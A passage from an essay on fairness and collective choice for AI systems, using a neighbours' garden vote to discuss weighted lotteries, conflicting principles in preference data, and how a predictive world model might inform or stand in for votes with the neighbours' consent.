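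*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, an abstract for a talk, starts from John Broome's theory that fairness requires us to respect people's claims in proportion to their strength, and argues for some randomness in algorithmic decisions. On one simple reading, people with equal claims to the large garden should hold a lottery with a 60 percent chance of a lawn. If each person in the minority has a claim ten times as strong, the chance of a lawn drops to 60 / 460, or about 13 percent. So even a lottery may require someone to compare how much is at stake for different people.

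Somebody has to apply the principles that a procedure produces. Suppose the neighbours agree that their garden should be safe for children and that old plants should stay, then notice that the oldest rose has long thorns at a toddler's eye level. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites findings that in a substantial portion of the preference data used to train AI systems, the principles conflict like this or favour no answer. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares the people who label such data to judges, and argues that current methods leave them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. Razeghi adds that many of these judgements show up only in the answers a system gives after release, so an audit of a fixed set of examples can miss them. Even a fair procedure for choosing principles may therefore need a further stage to settle what they mean.

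### What a world model can add to a vote

Knowledge of the world can remove some disagreements. Suppose the two neighbours who rank roses first do so only because they think a lawn would flood every winter. The Predictor puts the chance of flooding at 3 percent, and after seeing the evidence the two neighbours move the lawn to the top of their lists. The lawn now beats both vegetables and roses by 6 to 3, so the circle has disappeared. The lawn also has the most first places and the most Borda points, so the neighbours no longer need to argue about which voting rule to use.

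That result depends on the numbers, and better information may not produce agreement. People who learn that a lawn won't flood may find they disagree about noise. But a world model could estimate in advance which disagreements are about facts, by predicting how each neighbour would vote if they knew more. It could also show them what each voting rule would choose, who would be worse off, and whether anyone who uses the garden lacks a vote. In the college example, a forecast of how many poorer students would miss out on a grant might have led the company to change its training method.

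A sufficiently good Predictor could forecast the vote. Suppose it gives a 99.9 percent probability that the nine neighbours will choose the lawn. They might still want to vote, because otherwise the lawn would be something the machine did to their garden. For much the same reason, an accurate opinion poll doesn't replace an election. Once they have voted, "the neighbours chose the lawn" is an ordinary fact that any world model can include, and the machine can act on it.

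The neighbours might reasonably feel differently about small decisions. They may not want to vote every week on whether to mow, and could agree to let the machine act on its forecasts of their votes, with a right to object. The machine's authority would then come from that agreement, so they would have to make the agreement themselves and be able to withdraw it.
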